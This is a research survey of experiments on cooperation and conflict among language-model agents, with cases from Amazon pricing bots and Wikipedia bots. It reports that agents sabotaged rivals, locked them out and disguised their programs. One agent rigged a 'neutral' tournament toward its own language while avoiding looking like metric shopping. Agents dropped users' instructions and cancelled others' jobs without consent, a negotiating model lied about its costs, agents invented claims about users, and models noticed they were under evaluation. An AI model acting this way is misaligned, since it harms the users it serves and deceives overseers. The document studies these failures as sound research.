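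The developer mattered much more. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. Affonso attributes the differences to how each company trains its models, but can't tell from the study which part of the training is responsible.

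Some comparisons in the study are less reliable because the models faced different opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies. This difference could partly explain the gap between Claude Haiku, at about 40 percent, and the larger Claude models, at about 70 percent.

Models with similar overall cooperation rates could also behave very differently at the end of a game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this, so they could defect in the last round without fear of retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. In the earlier rounds it behaved much like a tit-for-tat player, cooperating 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated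 and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected.

Showing a model a longer history can also reduce cooperation, even without extra reasoning. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated when it saw no history, but only about 70 percent of the time when it saw a long one. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost every time in both cases. A high rate of cooperation may also be partly unrelated to the payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that language models' contributions to a public good can stay the same even when contributing returns nothing.

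These experiments don't show that capability or reasoning reliably raises or lowers cooperation. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its group's output, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a correlation.

### Shared resources and large groups

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and co-authors published GovSim, an early test of language models sharing a resource. The resource can recover if the agents leave enough of it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that smaller models consistently used it up, despite stating good intentions. Prompting agents to think about what would happen if everyone acted as they did made their use more sustainable.

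Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested newer models on a similar problem with groups of up to 256. Because asking a language model for every decision would be expensive in groups this large, each model wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, which played all 20 rounds. The prompt asked for either a collective strategy, which puts the group first, or a selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games.

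In the game closest to GovSim, each agent harvests either a restrained or a double share of a common stock. If everyone shows restraint, the stock grows back completely and each agent earns 2 per round, or 40 in total. If everyone takes a double share in the first round, each earns 4 and the stock never grows back.

In groups where every strategy was collective, Claude and GPT did well at all group sizes. Gemini did well in groups of four whatever the mix of strategies, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies got only halfway from the worst possible total to the best. Welfare also fell as the share of selfish strategies grew, especially in large groups. Newer models can therefore sustain a resource, depending on their instructions and the size of the group. The comparison with GovSim is loose, because GovSim's agents could talk and change their plans during the game.

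The other two games were a public goods game and a collective risk game. In the latter, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. If enough do, everyone gets 2, and those who didn't contribute keep an extra 1.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each picked a model and an attitude, played in random groups, and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. They ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations. At the end, average welfare, as a percentage of the range from worst to best, was:

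| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 91 | 15 |

In the public goods game, 4 percent means each user earned about 1.04 per round, compared with 2 under full cooperation. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents. Users were more likely to copy those with higher payoffs, which favoured selfish agents, even though groups with mostly selfish agents did badly.

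Small groups did better partly because some of them consisted entirely of collective agents by chance, and their success encouraged others to copy them. In the public goods game, members of small groups also had more incentive to contribute, since a contribution of 1 returned 0.5 to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of a stronger temptation to free-ride.

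### When retaliation is slow

A slow connection weakens the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two copies of a model play the game for 60 simulated seconds, choosing each second whether to cooperate or defect. A change of choice took effect and became visible to the other player only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompt described the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

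The results cover the last 20 seconds of each game, with ten games at each delay for GPT-5-mini and ten for Claude Sonnet 4. For both models, mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, so the shift was mainly in how often one agent defected while the other cooperated, which rose and then fell.

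At moderate delays, an agent could defect and see no immediate response. In one game, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its opponent was patient, and defected again. Moderate delays made it easy for the two agents to fall into chains of exploiting each other in turn. At longer delays, the temptation to defect was stronger, but fewer chains developed because each reply took so long. To check this explanation, Nishimoto and colleagues built a simple simulated player that usually played tit-for-tat and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay, and it produced the same U-shaped curve.

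The recovery might not appear in longer games. With a 20-second delay, a 60-second game leaves time for only about three successive replies. All the agents in this test also had the same assigned personality, which was highly agreeable, anxious and not very conscientious. Nishimoto and colleagues think the agreeableness explains why agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting, so less agreeable agents might produce a different curve.

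### Knowing what the other side would accept

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including several released in 2026, and found that knowing exactly what a deal was worth to the other agent sometimes made the outcome worse. Fearon's account of war, in which private information can prevent a deal that both sides want, might suggest that such knowledge would reduce the agents' losses.

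The clearest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model. Each buyer wanted one item and each seller had one to sell. Everyone named a price at the same time and could not revise it. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

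In one condition, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked within each side. In the other, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The instructions and the 30 markets stayed the same. For five of the models, the shares of the possible gains that the agents achieved were:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
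| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

Gains fell for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, the agents would have achieved over 99 percent of possible gains. Trades failed because buyers bid too little and sellers asked too much.

Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 20, so a trade would create a surplus of 60. An agent that knows only its own number risks losing the trade if it asks for too much, so the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask for 30. They trade at the midpoint, 50. If both agents know both numbers, the buyer might bid 35 because that still leaves the seller a profit of 15. Likewise, the seller might ask for 65 because that still leaves the buyer a gain of 15. The bid is then lower than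 the ask, so they don't trade and the whole surplus is lost.

Agents who know the surplus still have to agree on how to divide it. Any price from 20 to 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, because neither can gain by changing their price alone. In another equilibrium, the buyer bids 20, the seller asks for 80 and they don't trade. Larger surpluses leave more room for incompatible demands, and knowing exact values did the most harm in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin.

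Agents that can exchange offers have a chance to correct such demands. Erdogan and colleagues also had a buyer and a seller bargain over one item in up to six messages. Giving the agents exact values raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement to 100 percent, from 80 percent when they were told only that a profitable deal existed. But the split became very uneven, which was unfair to one side though not jointly bad. Sellers got 99 percent of the surplus when they moved first and 17 percent when they didn't.

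In one of these negotiations, the item was worth 26.6 to the buyer, a copy of GPT-5.1, and cost the seller, a copy of Claude Sonnet 5, 22.4. Neither agent knew the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted privately that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer then made a final offer of 26. The seller repeated the false claim and rejected the offer, so both got nothing, although a sale at 26 would have benefited both.

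In a third experiment, two agents traded quantities of two goods that they valued differently. Some trades gave one agent more but reduced the total gain. When agents were told each other's exact values instead of only which good the other preferred, GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains fell from 98 to 91 percent, as its agents made more counteroffers that helped themselves less than they hurt the other agent. The same change raised the share for the weaker GPT-6 Luna from 69 to 79 percent and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72 to 86. With ten goods, good trades were harder to find, and knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

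Exact values can help agents find a good deal, but can also encourage them to demand too much of it. Giving exact values to a separate copy of the model produced nearly the best possible results when that copy proposed trades to maximise the total gain and the agents could only accept or reject them.

### Familiar games, prompts and copies

One objection to all these experiments is that the models' training data includes discussions of the games. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may repeat a textbook answer that it wouldn't apply to an unfamiliar problem at work. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters, which helps, but the payoffs are still recognisable. Willis and colleagues and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues both named the public goods game in their prompts. Of these games, the company game of Yadav and colleagues is the least likely to have a familiar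 answer.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that models sometimes said they were in an evaluation, especially when researchers could read their full reasoning. A model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to why it acts. Erdogan and colleagues recorded 13 attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 to accept a loss-making deal, and in 11 of them the model recommended rejecting the deal in its written explanation.

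Prompts can also change the results. To reduce this problem, Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude, and in most cases the words produced similar strategies. But in the shared-resource game, all three models produced strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a prompt in story form on two of their models and found the same broad patterns. Affonso planned to vary the framing but did not do so at scale.

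Finally, most of the experiments use copies of one model, which tend to respond alike. If two copies always make the same choice in a single prisoner's dilemma, they can both cooperate or both defect, but neither can exploit the other. Agents from different companies can. The studies address these three problems to different degrees:

| Study | Unfamiliar or disguised game | Different wordings | Different models together |
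|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | New game | Explicit steps added | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No | For two models | No |
| Affonso | Neutral labels | Not at scale | 16 of 25 models |
| Willis and colleagues | No | Four words per attitude | In the imitation runs |
| Nishimoto and colleagues | New version of a known game | No | No |
| Erdogan and colleagues | New markets, standard rules | No | Six pairings |

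The auction result holds when the models differ. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models, with one model playing the buyers and the other the sellers. Every pair did 5 to 15 percentage points worse with exact values. In the trading game, the effect of exact values ranged from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of 24, depending on the pair and the market.

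## Language-model agents carrying out tasks for different users

An agent at work typically gets a request from a user and access to systems that other people's agents may also be using. It rarely gets a payoff table, so it has to find out whether those agents' goals conflict with its own. Two studies from 2026 put language models in this position. The users' requests were incompatible in one study, while in the other the users competed for something scarce but usually had room to compromise.

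### One backend, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of a software service that runs on a server. One agent was told to move it to Go, another to Rust and the third to TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine, but the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting four hours. They had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

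Agents built on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work and protected their own, and many went on to automate their sabotage, disguise their programs or lock rivals out of the system. The assumption was wrong at first, since each agent was only following its instructions. But once an agent had retaliated, the others had good reason to think it hostile.

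Each run ended in one of four ways: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, all three agents accepted a truce, or time ran out before any of these happened. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time.

Truces usually began when the agents realised that their rivals had different instructions and were not simply malicious. They left each other written apologies, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. The older models often failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do and kept escalating.

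The truce rate overstates how peacefully Mythos 5's agents behaved, because in some runs they won by force before they restored the other agents' access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action more quickly.

### What a truce gives the users

The 98 percent figure counts agreements between agents. Such a truce can leave every user without a migration, so whether it serves the users depends on what the agents agreed to. If the agents stop and ask a person, the users lose some time but can settle the matter themselves.

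In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a tournament to compare how well the backend performed in each language. In one, the Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the code over to the Rust agent and dropped their own users' instructions. The Rust agent had expected to win. It had looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and had reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

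Powell points out in work on war that the loser of such a contest may go back to fighting. These agents kept their word, but no user had agreed to the contest.

Suppose each user would gain 10 from a backend in the language they asked for and lose 3 from one in another language, compared with keeping the Python version. Each would lose 10 if a long fight between the agents made the service unreliable. If the agents are equally likely to win, the tournament's expected value to each user is (10 − 3 − 3)/3, or about 1.3, which is far better than fighting and slightly better than keeping Python. But if each user would lose 6 instead of 3 from the wrong language, the expected value is about −0.7 and all three users would rather their agents stopped, which the agents can't know without asking.

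### Similar agents crowding each other out

The same report describes agents that managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent has a reason to send requests more often, because one of them is then more likely to arrive when the system is free. If all the agents do this, their efforts cancel out, as the heating and cooling did in the room with two controllers, and the requests clog the system. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to respond alike, whereas in a group of people some would probably wait or try another approach. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a programming project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

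Anthropic gives no figure for an orderly queue with the same capacity, so it is unclear how many more jobs could have gone through. The researchers suggest that a shared forum might help agents agree on rules, depending on the model and its instructions. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) tests remedies for several such failures.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

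In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what a group of users with no common goal loses when each user has a separate agent. Their baseline was a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. They compared it with a team in which each agent served one user and could message the other agents, and with a silent team whose agents could not message each other.

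The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments: a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. Five models took part, though not all of them in every environment, and most scenarios had at least 20 runs for each arrangement. All but the three software scenarios form a benchmark called MAMUBench. For the two Claude models, the results as percentages were:

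| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software changes | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
| Group orders | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without another patient losing out, and the last row gives the share of runs in which the team met one user's particular request. The agents in every team in the table could exchange messages.

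### A shared computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens overnight, but the budget was 100 million. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and its use is commonly measured in them.) Nadia's jobs provided evidence for a product launch review on Monday. Viktor's were for a paper. Omar's were routine checks, and he told his agent to drop as many as necessary. Rosa said hers could wait until Friday.

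All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget after a little over five hours, when most of them are only a third done. Unfinished jobs score nothing. If Omar and Rosa gave way and Viktor ran half his jobs, the remaining jobs would need 99 million tokens and could finish.

A compromise was therefore possible, and two of the users had offered to accommodate the others. But each agent initially knew only its own user's wishes. Without messages, teams achieved 7 percent of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. Messages raised this to 30 and 12 percent, less than half of what the coordinators achieved.

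Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. In 96 percent of GPT-5.6-terra's runs with sixteen agents, no agent attempted anything in the last third of the night. Low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on unfinished jobs correlated with lower scores, although the larger teams also had different scenarios.

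Selfishness doesn't explain this inactivity, because the rules let any agent cancel any job, and an agent that cared only about its own user could have cancelled everyone else's. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or pause other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because cancelling almost anything early left more of the budget for jobs that could finish. The score doesn't count how users feel when they find that someone else's agent has cancelled their job.

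The most effective remedy was a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own and the final say over the budget. Teams with a lead did better at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. This comparison favours the lead, because it was told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

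### A queue for software changes

In the second environment, four agents each had to repair a change to a shared program and get it approved before a release deadline. They shared one or two machines for running the automated tests that the changes needed. In the hardest scenario, the four changes needed 130 minutes of testing, but the only machine was available for 105 minutes, so the best plan was to drop the least valuable change.

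Coordinators merged the more valuable of two changes first in 97 to 100 percent of cases, while teams did so in 19 to 49 percent. Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, with these results in the hardest scenario:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
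| Team and lead told the priorities, last change dropped at once | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead agent that knew no more than the others made the results worse. The Opus 5 agents didn't need a lead once they knew the priorities, but the Sonnet 5 agents did well only when something also made clear that the last change was excluded. The last two rows are based on five runs each.

### A full clinic

The clinic scenarios begin with a full appointment calendar. Urgent patients call during the morning, and to fit one in, an agent must move a routine patient to another time. Each caller has a separate agent, so there are between 17 and 52 agents.

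Half the scenarios scatter the important facts over several calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin needs a test today because a dentist has given him an antibiotic that can interact with it. In the easier version, he explains this himself. In the scattered version, he only asks to move next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while calling about her own inhaler. The percentages of urgent patients handled successfully were:

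| Model | Team, facts scattered | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 70.2 | 84.6 | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 44.8 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.9 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 44.9 | 70.2 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 67.9 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 92.1 |

For Sonnet 5 and both GPT models, most of the gap disappeared when each patient gave all the facts in one call, so these agents had mainly lacked information. GPT-5.6-sol's teams went from 36 points behind the coordinator to 4 points behind.

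Opus 5's agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. For 80 percent of the urgent patients they missed when facts were scattered, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end of the run. The agents tended to book these patients on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Messaging did not help either. On the same runs, Opus 5's teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without messaging and 69.5 percent with it. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes.

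Clearer instructions closed the gap between separate agents and a coordinator. The best set told agents not to settle for a later date or general advice before trying to move a routine appointment, to act on news about a patient even if it came from someone else, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent and Sonnet 5's from 65.3 to 91.8. The Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 coordinators had scored 84.3 and 74.2 percent without the instructions, which would probably have helped them too. Separate agents can therefore do the job well, but the results don't show whether they would beat a coordinator given the same instructions.

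### Group orders and unread messages

In the last environment, 4, 8 or 16 users asked their agents to arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request. In one scenario, four colleagues had $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, had left a note asking the group not to buy him an expensive certified gluten-free meal, because two gluten-free side dishes would do. Honouring the note brought the total to $91.90 and gave everyone else a proper meal.

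Across all 25 scenarios, coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as teams. In 94 to 99 percent of team runs that ended with an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But agents received messages only after finishing their current turn, so the agent could pay before reading the request. It had received the request before paying only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When it had, the team honoured the request in 56 to 68 percent of runs, compared with 19 to 36 percent when it hadn't.

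In 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model, agents also changed the order at least once in a way that went against the request. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such changes. Some of these changes may not have been selfish, since buying Darius the expensive meal would count as one. In more than half the runs with Claude models, an agent made up a claim about a user. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results.

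To test remedies, they took 142 failed runs by Opus 5 teams and 186 by Sonnet 5 teams and ran them again. Repeating a failed run without any change often succeeded by luck, so the first row is the baseline:

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while its agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| As above, plus notes on items and approval from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

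Adding house rules to the agents' instructions helped less. The rules required agents to consult everyone before ordering and to leave other people's items alone unless those people's agents had agreed. In a new set of runs, the rules raised the share of honoured requests from 44 to 58 percent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent for Sonnet 5. Most runs still contained changes that broke the user's request. Agents often did not follow the rules, and over 90 percent of the changes to another user's items came before any message from that user's agent.

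### Conflicting goals or missed information?

In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, security specialists explained the fight over the backend differently. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, suggested that agents can clash simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

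The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because in every run the agents had incompatible instructions and started out unaware of each other. But the choice of model mattered a great deal, since under these same conditions the models differed in how much damage they did and how often they stopped.

Comparing a coordinator with a team doesn't isolate the effect of goals either, because the coordinator not only works for all the users but also knows what they all want and has nobody to wait for. A cleaner test would keep the separate agents and change only their goals. The closest to this is a version of the software queue in which all four agents received a written charter telling them to treat the changes as one release, agree on an order and aim for the most valuable set.

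Averaged over the three scenarios, the charter raised results only from 81 to about 84 percent for Opus 5 and from 78 to about 80 percent for Sonnet 5. The coordinators reached 92 and 93 percent. Agents that received the release manager's priorities but no charter reached about 96 percent with Opus 5 and 83 percent with Sonnet 5. Knowing what mattered most to the release helped more than an instruction to care about it. The test is imperfect because the agents' original notes had already asked them to land the most valuable changes.

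Blocking agents from ordering while they had unread messages provides stronger evidence, since it left every agent's goal and instructions unchanged. Of every 100 failed runs, it turned 28 more into successes than a plain rerun did for Opus 5, and 32 more for Sonnet 5. Seeing the request may not explain the whole gain, since in one version of the analysis about 10 points of it remained for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5 after adjusting for whether the agent had seen the request.

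Other remedies are harder to classify. The clinic instructions did not change the patients' wishes, but they specified when an agent should act for someone other than its own caller. The team lead was an additional agent whose only goal was a good result for the group. Paliskara and colleagues write in a summary of the work that the right fix depended on the environment.

Agents with identical goals can fail in similar ways. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents joint tasks in an online game world. The best of the four models tested, most of them small, completed 52 percent of the tasks. Communication broke down, agents confused their roles, and teams lost track of shared plans.

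A test in Anthropic's August report shows how much missed information alone can worsen a group's decisions. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

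Using several agents can help when they share a goal. Anthropic researchers simulated a consultancy and a software team, and found that agents with a common goal produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent.

A poor result from agents with different users is therefore weak evidence that the users' goals caused it. In the shared budget and group order cases, users had often said what they would give up, and much of the loss occurred because their agents did not pass this on, read it or act on it. In the backend case, the goals did conflict because only one of the three languages could replace Python, although better information could have prevented the sabotage.

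### Limits of these experiments

Running all 74 MAMUBench scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and the cost limits how widely others can repeat the work. Paliskara and colleagues name cost and the large variation between runs as limitations. They used Claude models to judge whether an agent had consent to stop another user's job and whether a claim was fabricated, but didn't check these judgments against people's. The main scores don't depend on such judgments because they come directly from records of what the agents did.

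The values assigned to the jobs and software changes were somewhat arbitrary. When the researchers recalculated the scores using other values that kept the same ranking, the coordinator still scored higher than the team in most scenarios. With the original values, it scored higher in all 22 usable budget scenarios for Opus 5, and in 18 to 22 of 25 for the other models.

The choice of scenarios and software may have made the coordinators look better. While developing the clinic scenarios, the researchers selected ones that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80 percent of the time, without requiring the same of teams. There is also no standard software for running agents that serve different people, and the software used caused some failures. In the clinic, it retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of GPT-5.6-terra's 120 silent-team runs.

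Technical errors removed many runs, including more than half of Sonnet 5's runs in some tests of team leads. The users were simulated, and each team consisted of copies of one model. The remedies worked in settings where the researchers could appoint a lead, write the instructions or change the ordering platform. They may not be available to agents that meet in a workspace nobody designed for them.

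## Cases and records from deployed systems

Programs with different owners have interacted for decades on shopping sites, on Wikipedia and in financial markets. Some of their failures look like the result of conflicting goals, though none of the best-known cases is clearly good evidence that goal mismatch caused a jointly bad outcome. Good evidence requires that the agents' goals differed, that every party lost, and that no other explanation fits as well.

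### A textbook for $23.7 million

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon in 2011 for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, one at $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, at $2,198,177.95.

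The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, both let programs set their prices. As The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported, profnath charged 99.83 percent of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged about 127 percent of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* gives the second ratio more exactly, as 1.270589. Each time both programs updated, the prices therefore grew by a factor of

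0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Starting from the prices above, one round raises profnath's price to about $2.19 million and bordeebook's to about $2.79 million. Ten rounds multiply a price by 10.78, which almost exactly matches the rise from $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program automatically reset its own price to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Under the old rules, another 51 rounds would have returned the price to its peak.

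Prices keep rising like this whenever the two ratios multiply to more than 1. If both sellers undercut each other, prices fall instead. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could set their software to keep their prices, for example, $1 below their rivals'.

The sellers' goals may not have conflicted. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Bordeebook's markup is harder to explain, but a reader's comment on Language Log's *Book price puzzle* suggests that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. This guess fits the prices. If it is right, the sellers' goals were largely compatible, because a sale for bordeebook would also have been a sale for profnath.

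Nobody was going to pay millions for the book, so both sellers probably lost a little, at most the profit on one or two copies. Buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54.

The simplest explanation is that neither program had an upper price limit. A limit of $200 would have prevented the episode without changing what either seller wanted. The outcome also wasn't a Nash equilibrium. Profnath could improve its chance of a sale by cutting its price even if the other seller changed nothing, and it did so as soon as someone noticed. In the room with two controllers, by contrast, a controller that switches off while the other keeps running ends up worse off.

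### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers run programs called bots that make routine edits to Wikipedia. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied how often bots undid each other's work in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Bots edit far more than people do, however, and only about 0.2 percent of their edits reverted another bot, compared with about 8 percent for people reverting people. Among pairs with any reverts, each side had reverted the other in 46 percent of bot pairs and 9 percent of human pairs.

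Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meaning Wikipedia bots could disagree continuously, and blamed a lack of formal coordination between the bots' owners. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and those editions had slightly different naming rules.

A year later, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with seven language editions and data up to 2016. They also looked at what the bots were doing and found that most of the apparent fights were routine maintenance.

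In one example, an old title for the Wikipedia article on relations between Japan and the United States redirected readers to the current title. When an editor renamed the article in 2009, a bot called Xqbot updated the redirect. Seven months later another editor changed the name back, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This counts as a revert because DarknessBot restored the redirect to an earlier version. But the two bots had the same goal and ran the same code for this task.

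The largest example came in March 2013, when Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to English Wikipedia in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved its links between language editions to a central database, so Addbot was removing the old links from the pages. The volunteers who vet bots had approved the job.

Repairs to redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8 percent of the 561,936 reverts between bots on article pages. In 93.9 percent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. The 46 percent that Tsvetkova and colleagues found is consistent with this, because they counted pairs of bots across the whole encyclopedia. Two bots that each repair thousands of pages can easily undo each other's work on different pages without ever reverting each other on the same page.

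Geiger and Halfaker put the share of genuine conflicts at no more than 4 percent, with a best estimate of about 0.5 percent. They describe four fights in detail:

| Bots | Subject of the fight | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Two ways to write the same link | Incompatible formatting rules |
| CyberBot II and AnomieBOT | References with dead links | A bug in CyberBot II |
| RussBot and Cydebot | The name of a category | An administrator updated the instructions for only one bot |
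| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | What lists of mathematics topics should link to | Their developers wanted different lists |

In the first three cases, the programs had incompatible tasks although their developers didn't disagree. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, but the link they were changing looked the same to readers either way. CyberBot II did more damage because it deleted parts of references when it was supposed to add archived copies of dead links. AnomieBOT kept repairing the references, and the two bots made 396 reverts in total.

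Only the last fight reflected a disagreement between people. Mathematics editors used Mathbot's lists as an index and wanted them to include redirects and pages that list several meanings of a term. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage links to such pages, so other bots kept changing those links. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that the main lists would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep a separate set for the mathematics editors. Most of what each side wanted was therefore compatible, and the bots' repeated edits had been wasted.

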